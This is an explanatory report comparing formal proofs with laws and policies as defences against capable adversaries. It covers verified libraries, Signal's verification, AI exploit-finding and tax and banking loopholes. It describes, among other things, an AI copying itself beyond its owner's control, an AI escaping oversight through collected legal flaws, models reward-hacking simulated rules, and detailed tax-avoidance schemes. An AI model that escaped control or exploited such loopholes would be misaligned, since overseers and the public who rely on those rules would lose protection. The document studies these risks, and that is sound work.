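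The 239 theorems cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on a modelled Linux system and a RISC-V processor. Most phones and laptops have other processors, so they run different compiled code from the code in the proof.

Lim and colleagues think the bigger limit is the harness. They give the example of a library that reads a stream of data in pieces. It should never copy more than what remains of the stream, but it mistakenly compares each request with the stream's total length. If a program asks for 40 bytes of a 64-byte stream, the mistake causes no problem. If the program then asks for another 40, the library copies them all because 40 is less than 64, although only 24 are left. The last 16 bytes come from whatever lies next in memory.

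The fuzz harness for this library reads only once, so the theorem about the harness is true. But an attacker can still exploit the bug through any ordinary program that reads twice.

To see how common the problem might be, Lim and colleagues looked at 29 of the libraries with published proofs. On average, the harnesses called only 22.1 per cent of the functions a library offers to other programs. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5 per cent. This measure somewhat understates what the proofs cover, because a function the harness never calls may still run when another function calls it. But it also ignores the order of calls, and the problem in the stream example depends on that order.

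Lim and colleagues used AI agents to write wider harnesses that try calls in any legal order, which raised the average to 89.3 per cent. Ordinary testing with these harnesses soon found new bugs. Nobody has yet proved the wider theorems, which are much harder because a proof about every sequence of calls needs an invariant, as the spending guard's does, whereas a proof about one fixed sequence can simply step through the program. The harnesses don't cover OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet traffic and that attackers care about more than most of the others. Lim and colleagues left them out because each offers more than 2,000 functions, and nobody could properly review a harness of that size.

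The unproved functions were just as dangerous before the project, so an attacker who turns to them has no new routes and has lost those that the proofs closed. The defender's gain may still be small if most programs call the library in ways that no theorem covers.

### One build of Signal

The Signal protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), which reports that AI agents verified the protocol's core protections down to the machine instructions. Earlier proofs about such protocols usually covered only the design.

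People and AI models wrote the specifications together, and experts reviewed every one. The agents then wrote the proofs in Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines about the protocol's reasoning and 5.3 million about the compiled instructions, but Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary says only "over three million". The properties include secrecy for messages sent before and after an attacker briefly gets into a device. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) says the work took four weeks.

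The agents found no new flaws in the parts they verified, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*. That could mean Signal's code was already good, or that the specifications were too weak to expose flaws. DeepMind tested the second possibility by putting two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. The agents proved that the altered code was insecure in both cases, though two bugs are a small sample and both were already known. A mutation test like this might have helped Balancer.

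Libnanews' *Signal* puts the trusted base at only about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. The proof also assumes that the basic encryption functions work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proof covers one small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole of Signal's library. It doesn't cover the app on people's phones either.

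An attacker who wants someone's messages can infect their phone or trick them. The defender still seems better off. A flaw in the protocol might expose millions of conversations at once without a trace, but the attacker now has to target one phone at a time, and some victims will notice.

### When a move helps

A simple calculation shows what a proof is worth against an attacker who can choose. Let *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>, …, *c*<sub>*n*</sub> be the costs of the different routes into a system. A sensible attacker takes the cheapest, so the cost of an attack is

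$$C=\min(c_1,c_2,\ldots,c_n).$$

A proof that closes one route of attack raises the minimum effort an attacker needs only if that route was the easiest. The minimum then rises to the effort required by the next easiest route.

Suppose a saboteur could find a bug in a lift's controller for $1,000 or jam its door sensor with a coin for $10. Proving the controller correct leaves *C*, the cost of the cheapest attack, at $10. If the sensor is instead behind a locked panel and costs $5,000 to reach, the same proof raises *C* from $1,000 to $5,000. So the strong claim is true of the first lift and false of the second.

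The more places that remain open to attack, the more likely it is that one offers an easy route. If each of five places has a 1 per cent chance of hiding a flaw that an attacker has the resources to find, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent. With a hundred places, it is 63 per cent. HACMS left attackers a few narrow connections between programs, while the Anthropic project left them most of the functions of many libraries.

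It also matters who else relies on the places still open to attack. All 239 of the Anthropic project's theorems depend on Rocq's kernel and on one model of the processor. A mistake in either could undermine every theorem, but many people have a reason to look for it, and one correction repairs them all. Lean's developers fixed several kernel bugs within hours or days for this reason. A harness belongs to a single library, so a mistake in it may go unnoticed for years. However, a flaw in something that everybody uses is also worth more to attackers.

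Better AI makes it much easier to find flaws in public code, which an attacker can search day and night on rented computers. It hardly helps with opening a locked panel, because the attacker has to go there, though it may help them persuade a technician to hand over the key.

The defender also has a better chance of noticing an attack on a panel than one on an open-source library. An attacker can practise on a private copy of the library for months, unseen until the attack itself, but can't practise on a panel this way. If a camera has a 10 per cent chance of catching each attempt, an attacker who needs 20 attempts has about a 12 per cent chance of never being caught. KelpDAO's attackers had to work inside LayerZero's systems, where they could in principle have been caught, but they kept sending correct data to the monitoring tools.

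Detecting an attack helps little if a single success is catastrophic. A thief who gets past one check and takes at most 100 leaves the laboratory time to respond. The forged message to KelpDAO's bridge could have released everything the bridge held. An AI system that copies itself to computers outside its owner's control might be worse still, because there may be no way to recover every copy. For harms like that, a defender should ask whether *C* is high enough to stop the attacker, since raising it a little may only delay the attack by a few weeks.

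### What the defender can lose

A proof can leave the defender worse off than having no proof if people trust it too much. After DeepMind's announcement, Tom's Hardware called the proof "complete" and concluded that Signal was safe, while ETV Bharat reported in its headline that WhatsApp's encryption had also been proven to work. A reader of either could easily decide that there was nothing left to worry about.

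Lim and colleagues fear the same for libraries. A programmer who sees the word "verified" is unlikely to ask which sequence of calls the theorem covers. If that programmer then drops the usual tests, the library becomes less safe than it was before the proof, because the proof closed one route of attack but dropping the tests left another unguarded.

It is hard to say how often a proof makes people look less hard for flaws. Researchers seem to have done so with WPA2 because the protocol had a proof. But the seL4 team still tests what its proofs assume, and the Anthropic project looked for bugs and found hundreds. In principle, publishing the exact theorem in words that a programmer can understand would remedy the problem with little effort. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) does this for xv6, a small operating system that AI agents helped to verify. The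 researchers insist that they proved one precise statement, not a vague claim that xv6 is "correct or bug-free".

A more serious worry is that the places outside the proof are getting easier to attack. Anthropic asked two of its models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and its successor, Mythos Preview, succeeded 181 times. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* explains that the test was easier than a real attack because each attempt started from a known crash and the browser's outer protections were missing. But Anthropic also used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to take full control of a machine for less than $2,000.

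Those were mostly errors in memory use, which proofs are good at excluding. *Logic bugs*, in which a program breaks a rule its designers had in mind, are more of a problem, because a proof that a program never crashes may not rule them out. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs. Reading only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

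Some of the rise came from memory, since the newer models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing any code. On the nine bugs unknown to all three models, the scores were zero, one and five, which is still a steep rise.

In another part of the test, the researchers told Claude Mythos 5 which rule each program was supposed to follow. Its score rose from 11 to 20 out of 21 with one method, and from 8 to 21 with another. A clearly stated rule therefore makes it much easier to find where code breaks it. Defenders who publish their assumptions, as good practice requires, give attackers the same help.

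The tests also covered the kind of software that proofs assume works correctly. The model found new flaws in the Rust compiler and in the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before Linux runs them. It found another in Caliptra, a chip component meant to ensure that a computer starts only approved software.

Cheaper search doesn't help an attacker on a closed route, because there is nothing there to find, but it lowers the cost of every open route that depends on search. Suppose a proof raises the attacker's cost, *C*, from $1,000 to $5,000, and AI then cuts that cost tenfold by making search cheaper. The attack now costs $500 with the proof and $100 without it, so the proof still multiplies the cost by five. But if the prize is worth $2,000, the proof used to make the attack unprofitable and no longer does.

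Defenders can search for flaws too, and they can start before the code is released. But they also have to fix what they find. Help Net Security reports that in one survey, 37 per cent of security leaders said their biggest obstacle was finding more flaws than they could fix. A proof helps here because it can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

Proofs are also becoming easier to produce. Verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, while the Signal work took four weeks, although the two projects differ a lot and DeepMind hasn't published the cost of its computing. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make verification affordable for ordinary software, and that he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to code written by hand. He also thought it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker, but the Lean bugs of 2026 have made that harder to believe.

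If attacks and proofs both become easy to produce, people who can say what a proof ought to cover will be scarce. Lim and colleagues conclude that specification is now the bottleneck, as do Tolmach and Klaus. The xv6 project supports this conclusion. Its agents wrote most of a 1.6-million-line proof for 6,657 lines of code, but the researchers still had to design the overall plan, and their instructions to the agents were three times as long as their paper.

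### One layer among several, or the only path

Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI security, takes all this to mean that a proof should be one layer of protection among several. People in security compare such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where an attacker gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Dougherty's point is that a verified program may have no holes itself, but the system around it still does, because of side channels such as timing and because the specification may be wrong about the world.

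Tegmark and Omohundro disagree. The subtitle of their 2023 paper calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI", meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level. They reason that a sufficiently intelligent system will find any flaw. It can search with almost no effort, so every open route is easy and *C* is close to zero, however many imperfect layers there are. On this reasoning, only a system with no open route is safe. Omohundro has told Dougherty that he would rather try to close the gap between the specification and the world than fully embrace defence in depth.

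The Swiss cheese picture slightly overstates how safe the defender is. As with several proof checkers, an adversary who can study the layers one at a time doesn't have to wait for the holes to line up by chance, and each new layer only adds to the work. That extra work is useful against a criminal with a limited budget, but it would hardly hinder the kind of system Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind.

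Layered defences work much better if an attacker can't practise on each layer separately, or if an alarm goes off when the first one fails. In HACMS, the attackers started past one layer and got no further. CompCert's missing limit did no harm because the assembler caught the bad number. Both cases support Dougherty's view, although neither involved an opponent much cleverer than the defenders.

If Dougherty is right, verified components will hold, successful attacks will come through specifications, side channels and people, and defenders with good monitoring and backups will suffer less than those who rely on the proof alone. If Tegmark and Omohundro are right, extra layers will help against today's AI systems but fail, perhaps suddenly, once an AI can defeat them all together, while systems protected by proofs that extend down to the hardware and cover every harmful effect will survive.

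The record so far matches Dougherty's prediction better, but it could hardly support Tegmark and Omohundro's, because nobody has built a system with the complete proof they want or tested any system against an AI as capable as the one they fear. Their argument that imperfect layers fail against such an AI is plausible, but their assumption that people can close every other route is weaker. Each proof about WPA2 left something out, and a proof against a harm like manipulation has no agreed specification to start from. If some route always stays open, their own reasoning implies that no path, including proof, leads to control.

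Dougherty more or less accepts that a superintelligent system could probably get out of a verified box through a side channel. But Dougherty is betting that AI will become superhuman at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous, and that people can use the interval to verify the software that everything else depends on. One researcher who works on keeping untrusted AI systems under control told Dougherty that the plan relied heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, and asked for some assurance that it wasn't broken. After the proofs of 2026, the prediction about proof writing looks good, but whether people can verify that software in time depends on how long the interval lasts.

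For now, the two camps want much of the same work done. Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, lists Tegmark's foundation as a partner in Signal Shot, a separate attempt to verify the Signal protocol and its code. The camps would disagree about what to do once such a project is finished. Dougherty would add monitoring and a sandbox around the verified code. Tegmark and Omohundro think a powerful enough AI system should not run at all until somebody has proved what the project left unproved.

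## How do adversaries exploit laws and other institutional rules?

Companies, officials and AI developers mostly work under *institutional rules*, meaning laws, regulations, contracts and internal policies that people apply. Suppose the laboratory's policy requires the director to sign any order above $1,000. A buyer wants a $3,000 instrument but expects the director to refuse, so the buyer orders it in four parts at $750 each. Every order obeys the policy, and the director never sees the purchase.

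The buyer has used a *loophole*, which is conduct that follows the wording of an institutional rule but defeats its purpose. A loophole is the institutional counterpart of a specification gap.

### How a loophole works

The director wants to review important spending. Importance is hard to check, so the policy uses the price on the order, which is easy to check and usually reflects importance. The buyer looks for a way to make an important purchase at a price that avoids review, and can create one by splitting the order into smaller ones. The search is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the effort.

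Exploiting tax law can be very profitable. *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) reconstructs, in a simplified model, the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich, a scheme that multinational companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020. Ireland followed an old British test under which a company belonged, for tax purposes, to the country its managers ran it from. A company registered in Ireland but run from Bermuda therefore escaped Irish tax, and Bermuda did not tax profits.

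Suppose a company earns $300 million in Germany, has no costs and pays tax there at 30 per cent, so it owes $90 million. Now suppose it first gives its patents to an Irish company run from Bermuda. The Irish company licenses them to a Dutch company, which licenses them to the German one. Each company pays 90 per cent of what it receives to the company that licensed the patents to it, as in Fratrič and colleagues' model.

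| Company | Receives | Pays on | Keeps | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | $300m | $270m | $30m | $9m |
| Dutch | $270m | $243m | $27m | $6.75m |
| Irish, run from Bermuda | $243m | nothing | $243m | nothing |

At a Dutch rate of 25 per cent, the group pays $15.75 million in tax instead of $90 million. The Dutch company is in the chain because a European directive lets royalties pass between member states untaxed, and the Netherlands charged no tax on royalties sent to Bermuda. All the companies and contracts exist, and the arrangement doesn't require anyone to lie to a tax office.

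Specialist American tax lawyers often charge more than $1,000 an hour, according to *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025). At $1,000 an hour, the one-year saving of about $74 million would pay a lawyer to look for loopholes full-time for about 37 years. Fratrič and colleagues cite an estimate that shifting profits between countries costs governments about 10 per cent of the corporate tax they collect.

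Banks similarly exploited the rules that limit their risks. The 1988 Basel Accord required banks to have capital, mostly shareholders' money, equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. An ordinary business loan counted in full, but a promise to lend that lasted less than a year didn't count at all, because regulators considered short promises safe.

A bank with $100 million of business loans therefore needed $8 million of capital. It could instead set up a separate company, called a *conduit*, to buy the loans with investors' money, and promise to repay the investors if the conduit couldn't. If the promise ran for 364 days and the bank renewed it every year, the bank kept most of the risk but needed no capital for it. In 2004 American regulators began to require a tenth of the normal capital for these promises, or $0.8 million in this example.

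Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without Risk Transfer*, found that banks had used conduits to hold $1.3 trillion in assets. Banks with less capital made more use of guarantees that lowered their capital requirements. When investors fled in 2007, the banks bore most of the losses, which they were supposed to have held capital to cover.

### Why nobody writes a rule without loopholes

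Economists can explain part of this. If 30 yes-or-no facts could matter to a contract, there are more than a billion combinations, and no one can negotiate a clause for each. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, concluded that what matters is who has the right to decide the cases a contract leaves out, which they called the *residual right of control*. Many arguments about loopholes are about who holds this right. With a tax law, either the taxpayer keeps any benefit the wording allows, or a court may decide afterwards that the benefit was never intended.

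The legal scholar Leo Katz disagrees with this account, which implies that better drafting would at least reduce the number of loopholes. In *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), he argues that most loopholes arise the way tactical tricks arise in voting and have nothing to do with rules that cover too much or too little.

The main example in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Real Reason for Loopholes* is the *killer amendment*. It assumes a parliament with three groups of equal size.

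| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Amended bill | Original bill | No new law |
| B | Original bill | No new law | Amended bill |
| C | No new law | Amended bill | Original bill |

Groups A and B would pass the original bill in a straight vote, so an opponent proposes the amendment. Groups A and C vote for it because both prefer the amended bill to the original. Groups B and C then vote the amended bill down. The opponent has defeated a bill that would have passed, though nobody lied, broke a rule or changed their mind. Katz reads the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem as implying that every minimally reasonable voting system allows such tricks.

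Katz then applies the same argument to laws, with legal criteria in place of the groups of voters. Overcoming Bias' *More Random Hypocrisy* quotes his example of deciding who earned the income from an investment. The criteria are who controls the asset, who may lend it and who may sell it, and different people can meet different criteria. A lawyer who splits these powers in a new way adds an option, as the amendment did, and can change who counts as the earner. Every law that applies several criteria must therefore have loopholes. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, offer formal proofs that all reasonable legal systems are open to such schemes and that rules against evasion can have only limited success.

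The argument explains why longer statutes don't end the problem, but it proves less than Katz suggests. It shows that some manipulation is always possible, but not how much anyone gains from it. It also applies only to rules with multiple criteria that can conflict, and a cap on the money leaving one bank account has only one criterion. If a law scores every option on a scale fixed in advance, adding an option can't change how two others compare. Katz replies that a single score only hides the influence of the extra option. This reply is hard to accept when the scale is fixed, although few laws use a fixed scale.

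Katz also rejects the usual view that loopholes are gaps between a law's letter and its purpose. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong* points out that people would rather mislead than lie even when no law is involved. That may be so, but the usual view fits the bank guarantees well. The regulators wanted capital held against risks but measured the length of a promise, so the banks made theirs 364 days long. It is also hard to agree with Katz that someone who exploits a loophole deserves no more criticism than a shrewd parliamentarian, because the purpose of the capital rule was clear and other people relied on it.

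### Working on the people behind the rule

Institutional rules work only through legislators, officials and judges, and an adversary can influence any of them without finding a loophole, for example through campaign funding or persistent argument. A proof checker can have bugs, but it can't be influenced in these ways.

Adversaries can get exceptions written into the law. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), lists provisions of the 2017 American tax law that favoured particular groups, including a break for oil and gas partnerships. He compares them to *backdoors*, the secret entrances that a dishonest programmer leaves in software. Lobbyists can also stop lawmakers from closing loopholes. For decades, managers of American investment funds have paid the lower capital gains tax rate on a share of profits that is in effect their pay. Schneier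 on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026) notes that several administrations have tried to end this and failed.

A regulator can also come to serve the businesses it regulates, which economists call *capture*. The American Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the lenders it supervised, and those lenders could choose a different regulator. Countrywide, one of the largest mortgage lenders, switched to the office in 2007 and was close to collapse within a year. Congress later abolished the office. Multinational companies can make the same kind of choice between countries. The Double Irish tax scheme depended on combining the laws of several countries. Ireland closed it by changing its own test for tax residence, but companies already using the scheme could keep it until the end of 2020.

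Often the adversary just hopes that nobody looks. Blair-Stanek and colleagues distinguish tax schemes that are *correct*, meaning that they would survive in court, from those that are merely *viable*, meaning that a lawyer can give a reasonable basis for them. Many schemes are only viable, and their users count on not having an audit. Suppose such a scheme saves $10 million, the chance of an audit is 10 per cent, and an audit always leads to the full tax bill and a penalty of 40 per cent. Leaving out interest and legal fees, the expected gain is

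$$0.9\times \$10\text{m} - 0.1\times \$4\text{m} = \$8.6\text{m}.$$

The tax office would have to audit more than 71 per cent of such tax schemes to make them unprofitable. Under American law, a taxpayer can often avoid the penalty by disclosing a scheme that has a reasonable basis, and the scheme is then profitable at any audit rate below 100 per cent.

A taxpayer who eventually loses may still delay the outcome for years. In *Blum v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit ruled in November 2026 on a dispute over the 1999 tax year. Scott and Audrey Blum had claimed a $78.5 million loss from a tax shelter. One court had already rejected the shelter, and the remaining argument was about whether the tax authority had acted in time. The Blums lost again and owe about $22 million in tax and penalties. Interest on unpaid tax makes delay less attractive,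 but charging interest doesn't help when a rule is meant to prevent a bank failure or an accident.

### The company that lasted six days

Courts can refuse to accept a loophole. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in another business, and she wanted to sell the shares and keep the money. If her company had just transferred the shares to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend, at a high rate. But the law let companies reorganise without triggering that tax.

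Gregory therefore set up a new company called Averill. Her old company transferred the shares to Averill, which passed them to her and dissolved six days after its creation, having done nothing else. Gregory sold the shares for about $133,000 and paid only the lower tax on a capital gain. The tax appeals board accepted this because each step matched the words of the statute.

In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court agreed that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, and that Gregory had followed the statute's terms. But it ruled against her because the statute was about reorganising a business, and no business had been involved. It called the transaction "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization". Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026) quotes that phrase in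 reporting on a recent case that builds on *Gregory*.

American courts developed the idea into the *economic substance doctrine*, which Congress wrote into law in 2010. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it apart from tax. Canada, Australia, Britain and many other countries have *general anti-avoidance rules*, which similarly let authorities cancel tax benefits obtained by artificial means.

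A modern version is a scheme that the telecommunications company Liberty Global called Project Soy, which exploited a gap between the dates on which two provisions of the 2017 tax law took effect. According to Bloomberg Tax's *U.S. Appeals Court Upholds Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026), the first three steps created artificial earnings, and in the fourth the company sold a subsidiary and used those earnings to offset the gain. The company claimed a deduction of $2.4 billion and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

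In April 2026 an appeals court rejected the claim by two votes to one, and National Law Review's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026) reports that the court also upheld a 40 per cent penalty. Liberty Global had argued that some of its steps were ordinary business transactions, which the doctrine doesn't cover. The court answered that a company can't protect a scheme by building it out of ordinary steps. In August the full court declined, by nine votes to three, to rehear the case.

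### Precise rules and broad standards

The laboratory could use the same method and require the director's signature for "any significant purchase", however the buyer divides it. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) analyses the choice between a standard like this and a rule. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, takes more work to write because somebody has to settle its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as a ban on driving at excessive speed, takes more work to use because drivers, police and judges have to decide what it means each time. Rules therefore suit conduct that is common and much the same in every case, while standards suit conduct that is rare and varied.

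Most tax payments are routine, and every new tax avoidance scheme is different from the last. Kaplow's reasoning therefore supports writing precise rules for ordinary cases and a broad standard for the rest, as many countries do.

The possibility of an adversary is another reason to prefer a vague policy. An adversarial buyer knows that a $999 order is safe under the precise policy, but under the vague one has to guess what the director will call significant. Unfortunately, an honest colleague who orders gloves four times in a month because the laboratory keeps running out has to guess too.

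The statute applies the economic substance doctrine to transactions for which it is "relevant" but doesn't define the word. In *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), the Tenth Circuit majority held that the doctrine is relevant whenever a taxpayer uses the tax code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* complains of an "I know it when I see it" approach. Judge Eid, dissenting, thought the majority's test left too much to the courts and the government, and wanted judges to ask first how earlier courts had used the doctrine. The US Tax Court had required a separate first step of that kind in *Patel* in 2025. Mondaq's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand On Economic Substance* warns that the Tax Court may now have to apply different tests to taxpayers in different parts of the country.

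The objection has some force, since a company that guesses wrong may face a 40 per cent penalty. But Liberty Global is a poor example of an innocent mistake. It carried out a scheme with a code name, and the trial judge found no substantial reason for it other than avoiding tax. Britain tries to spare the innocent with a narrower test. Its general rule, from 2013, applies only if nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. That gives honest taxpayers more certainty but also lets through any scheme that a respectable adviser could defend.

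It is hard to say how well these standards work overall. The American tax authority won both *Liberty Global* and *Patel*, but it had found those schemes and chosen to fight them. Those wins don't show how many schemes the doctrine prevented or how many nobody noticed.

A standard moves the attack from the wording of the rule to the evidence of intent. If the test requires a business purpose, advisers will make sure that the files document one. For example, the buyer can write a memo about why the laboratory needed four separate parts. A judge can examine that evidence but can still misjudge the buyer's intentions.

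### AI as a finder of loopholes

In 2021 Schneier predicted that AI systems would find weaknesses in social, economic and political systems at a speed, scale and scope that people can't match. He argued that the tax code is like a program that takes a year's financial information and produces the amount owed. Its bugs are loopholes, and its hackers are accountants and lawyers. American tax statutes, regulations and rulings run to about 70,000 pages and can interact in many unexpected ways.

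By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found hundreds of software flaws, and Schneier expected such models to be equally good at finding tax loopholes. He was confident that the big investment banks were already secretly looking for them, but gave no evidence.

The comparison holds for finding candidate exploits, but less well for testing them. An AI system that attacks software can run each exploit and see at once whether it works, while a tax scheme has to be judged by an expensive expert, whom a court may overrule years later. In *When AIs Start Hacking* (Schneier on Security, 2021), Schneier similarly called the ambiguity of most human systems a near-term defence against AI. That seems to conflict with his claim, also from 2021, that flexible norms are easier to hack than rigid rules because they are open to interpretation. Both can be right, because ambiguity gives a person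 with a good lawyer more room to argue but makes it harder for an automated search to detect success.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested two AI models on 36 known American tax schemes, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct. They gave the models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a scheme. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 schemes that worked, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced seven.

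One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. It uses a *straddle*, a pair of bets in which one side must gain what the other loses. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90 per cent of a fund that holds a straddle, and each side moves by $100. The fund closes the losing side first, and the taxpayer reports a loss of $90. Other investors then put in money until the taxpayer's share falls to 10 per cent. Later that year the fund closes the winning side, and the taxpayer reports a gain of $10. The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer can deduct a net loss of $80.

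The models were worse at checking schemes. When the researchers changed one step in each known scheme so that it could not work, three more advanced models judged 12 to 20 of the 36 altered schemes viable. When asked instead whether each altered scheme was correct, all three models rejected every one, but only because the researchers had reworded the changes until they did. All these models are now old, and newer ones may be much better at both tasks.

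Fratrič and colleagues avoided the checking problem by translating a small part of five jurisdictions' law into code. Their program searched for arrangements of subsidiaries, patent transfers and patent licences that left the company with more after tax. Every arrangement they compared did the same business in the same countries, so a sound tax system would have left about the same profit each time. Instead, profits fell in sharp steps from one group of arrangements to the next, and the most profitable group relied heavily on two Dutch provisions. A second program identified the structure these arrangements shared, the Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich.

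Like the round-trip property for Balancer, the method exposes a fault by comparing results that should match. But the researchers already knew the scheme and chose which laws to translate. They call translation the biggest obstacle because the language models they tried could not do it reliably enough.

### Laws that fail all at once

In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sadler and Sherburn (2025) worry about flaws in the law that could paralyse a government. They are named after *zero-day* vulnerabilities, software flaws that attackers can use before the maker knows about them. A legal zero-day must be a new discovery about how existing law works, come from outside the legal system, take effect without a court case, cause serious disruption, and take weeks or months to fix.

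Sadler and Sherburn's example is Australia's constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017, several members turned out to hold a second citizenship, often through a parent and without knowing it. The Deputy Prime Minister lost his seat, and the government lost its majority for a few weeks. Sadler and Sherburn write that this paralysed normal government for about 18 months, which is an exaggeration, since parliament legalised same-sex marriage during that time. The case also fits their definition only loosely, because although some members resigned at once, the High Court had to rule on the Deputy Prime Minister.

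An AI system that wanted to escape oversight could collect flaws in laws and use them when a regulator tried to intervene. Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to plant flaws in real statutes to test whether models could find them. For example, a lawyer might slightly narrow a definition so that a later section no longer banned what everyone assumed it banned. Each puzzle took three to ten hours to write. The models saw both the original and the altered text, had no internet access, and had to explain the flaw.

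The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 10 per cent, and the worst, o4-mini, scored 1.85 per cent. The margin of error on the top score was 13.5 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. It is also unclear whether the test was too easy or too hard, because the lawyers had made it easier by shortening the statutes, but a model that found a genuine flaw other than the planted one got no credit. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the low scores are weak evidence about what the best AI systems can do now.

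### Loopholes that nobody asked for

A model may also find loopholes when nobody tells it to look. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real rules whose loopholes the authorities later closed. They removed the fixes, gave a model the rules, and trained it to score as many points as it could under them. Another AI model simulated what each plan would achieve. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the researchers added a patch that banned it.

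In one system, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. An airline may charge less for a flight from A to C with a change at B than for a flight from A to B. The trained model recommended buying the longer ticket and leaving at B. It also recommended taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to C, and keeping the booking separate from any frequent-flyer account, which the airline could penalize.

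Across the 32 real systems, the trained model found 61 per cent of the loopholes that the authorities had closed, while the untrained model found 54 per cent when asked many times. On 20 rule systems set in invented worlds, the untrained model did better, with 61 per cent against the trained model's 52. These results are not strong evidence that training teaches a model to find loopholes. The model evidently had much of the ability before training, and it may have read about some of the real loopholes.

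The results on defences are more worrying. Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. Liu and colleagues also ran five systems for 100 rounds of training and patching. By the end, the airline rules had 54 patches, and the model had found 65 loopholes. Later plans often kept the old trick and changed only what the patch mentioned. In the laboratory, a ban on splitting an order within one day would lead the buyer to spread it over a week. When asked to review its own plans, the model recognised only 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative.

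All this happened in a simulation with a fairly small model. Liu and colleagues present it as evidence of a mechanism and don't claim to measure real damage. They didn't test the model against human investigators or courts, so the study doesn't show how it would have fared against something like the economic substance doctrine.

Governments can run the same search before a law takes effect. In a simulation of American drug patents, the model's first patch matched a fix that Congress made in 2003, and later ones resembled bills that Congress had still not passed in 2026. Blair-Stanek and colleagues have shared all 36 of their schemes with researchers at the tax authority but published only five. AI could also make enforcement cheaper. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes AI agents that look for tax evasion, and others that may one day decide which laws to enforce and against whom.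 If agents made those decisions, they would be another target for anyone who wanted to escape a rule.

Finding a loophole early helps only if somebody closes it. Schneier points out that software makers can patch a flaw in days, while a country usually needs years to change its tax code. Officials sometimes act faster. The 2017 tax law limited the deduction for property taxes starting in 2018, so people tried to pay their 2018 bills early, and the tax authority ruled before the end of 2017 that this mostly wouldn't work. But the tax break for fund managers has lasted for decades, even though everyone involved knows how it works.

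## Are proofs less exposed to a capable adversary than institutional rules?

Some people conclude from loopholes like these that laws and policies can't restrain a capable AI system, and that only mathematics can. But formal specifications have gaps too, so a critic can reply that whatever defeats laws also defeats proofs. This *parity argument* has three premises:

1. A safeguard fails if it allows a harmful action that the adversary can find.
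2. Every institutional rule allows such an action.
3. Every formal specification allows one too.

The argument works well against anyone who dismisses laws because of their loopholes but would trust a proof that a system "never manipulates anyone". Balancer's attackers, much like the companies that used the Double Irish, looked for profitable conduct that the wording had left out.

The argument works less well for simple harms. If the laboratory cares only about the money in one account, the limit "No more than 100 may leave this account" has no gap, whether the laboratory writes it into a staff policy or proves that the spending guard enforces it. The second and third premises are therefore both false here. But a buyer can ignore the policy and pay out 400, while no request to the guard can cause that. An institutional rule can fail through a loophole in its wording or through disobedience,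 and a proof rules out only the disobedience, if its model is accurate.

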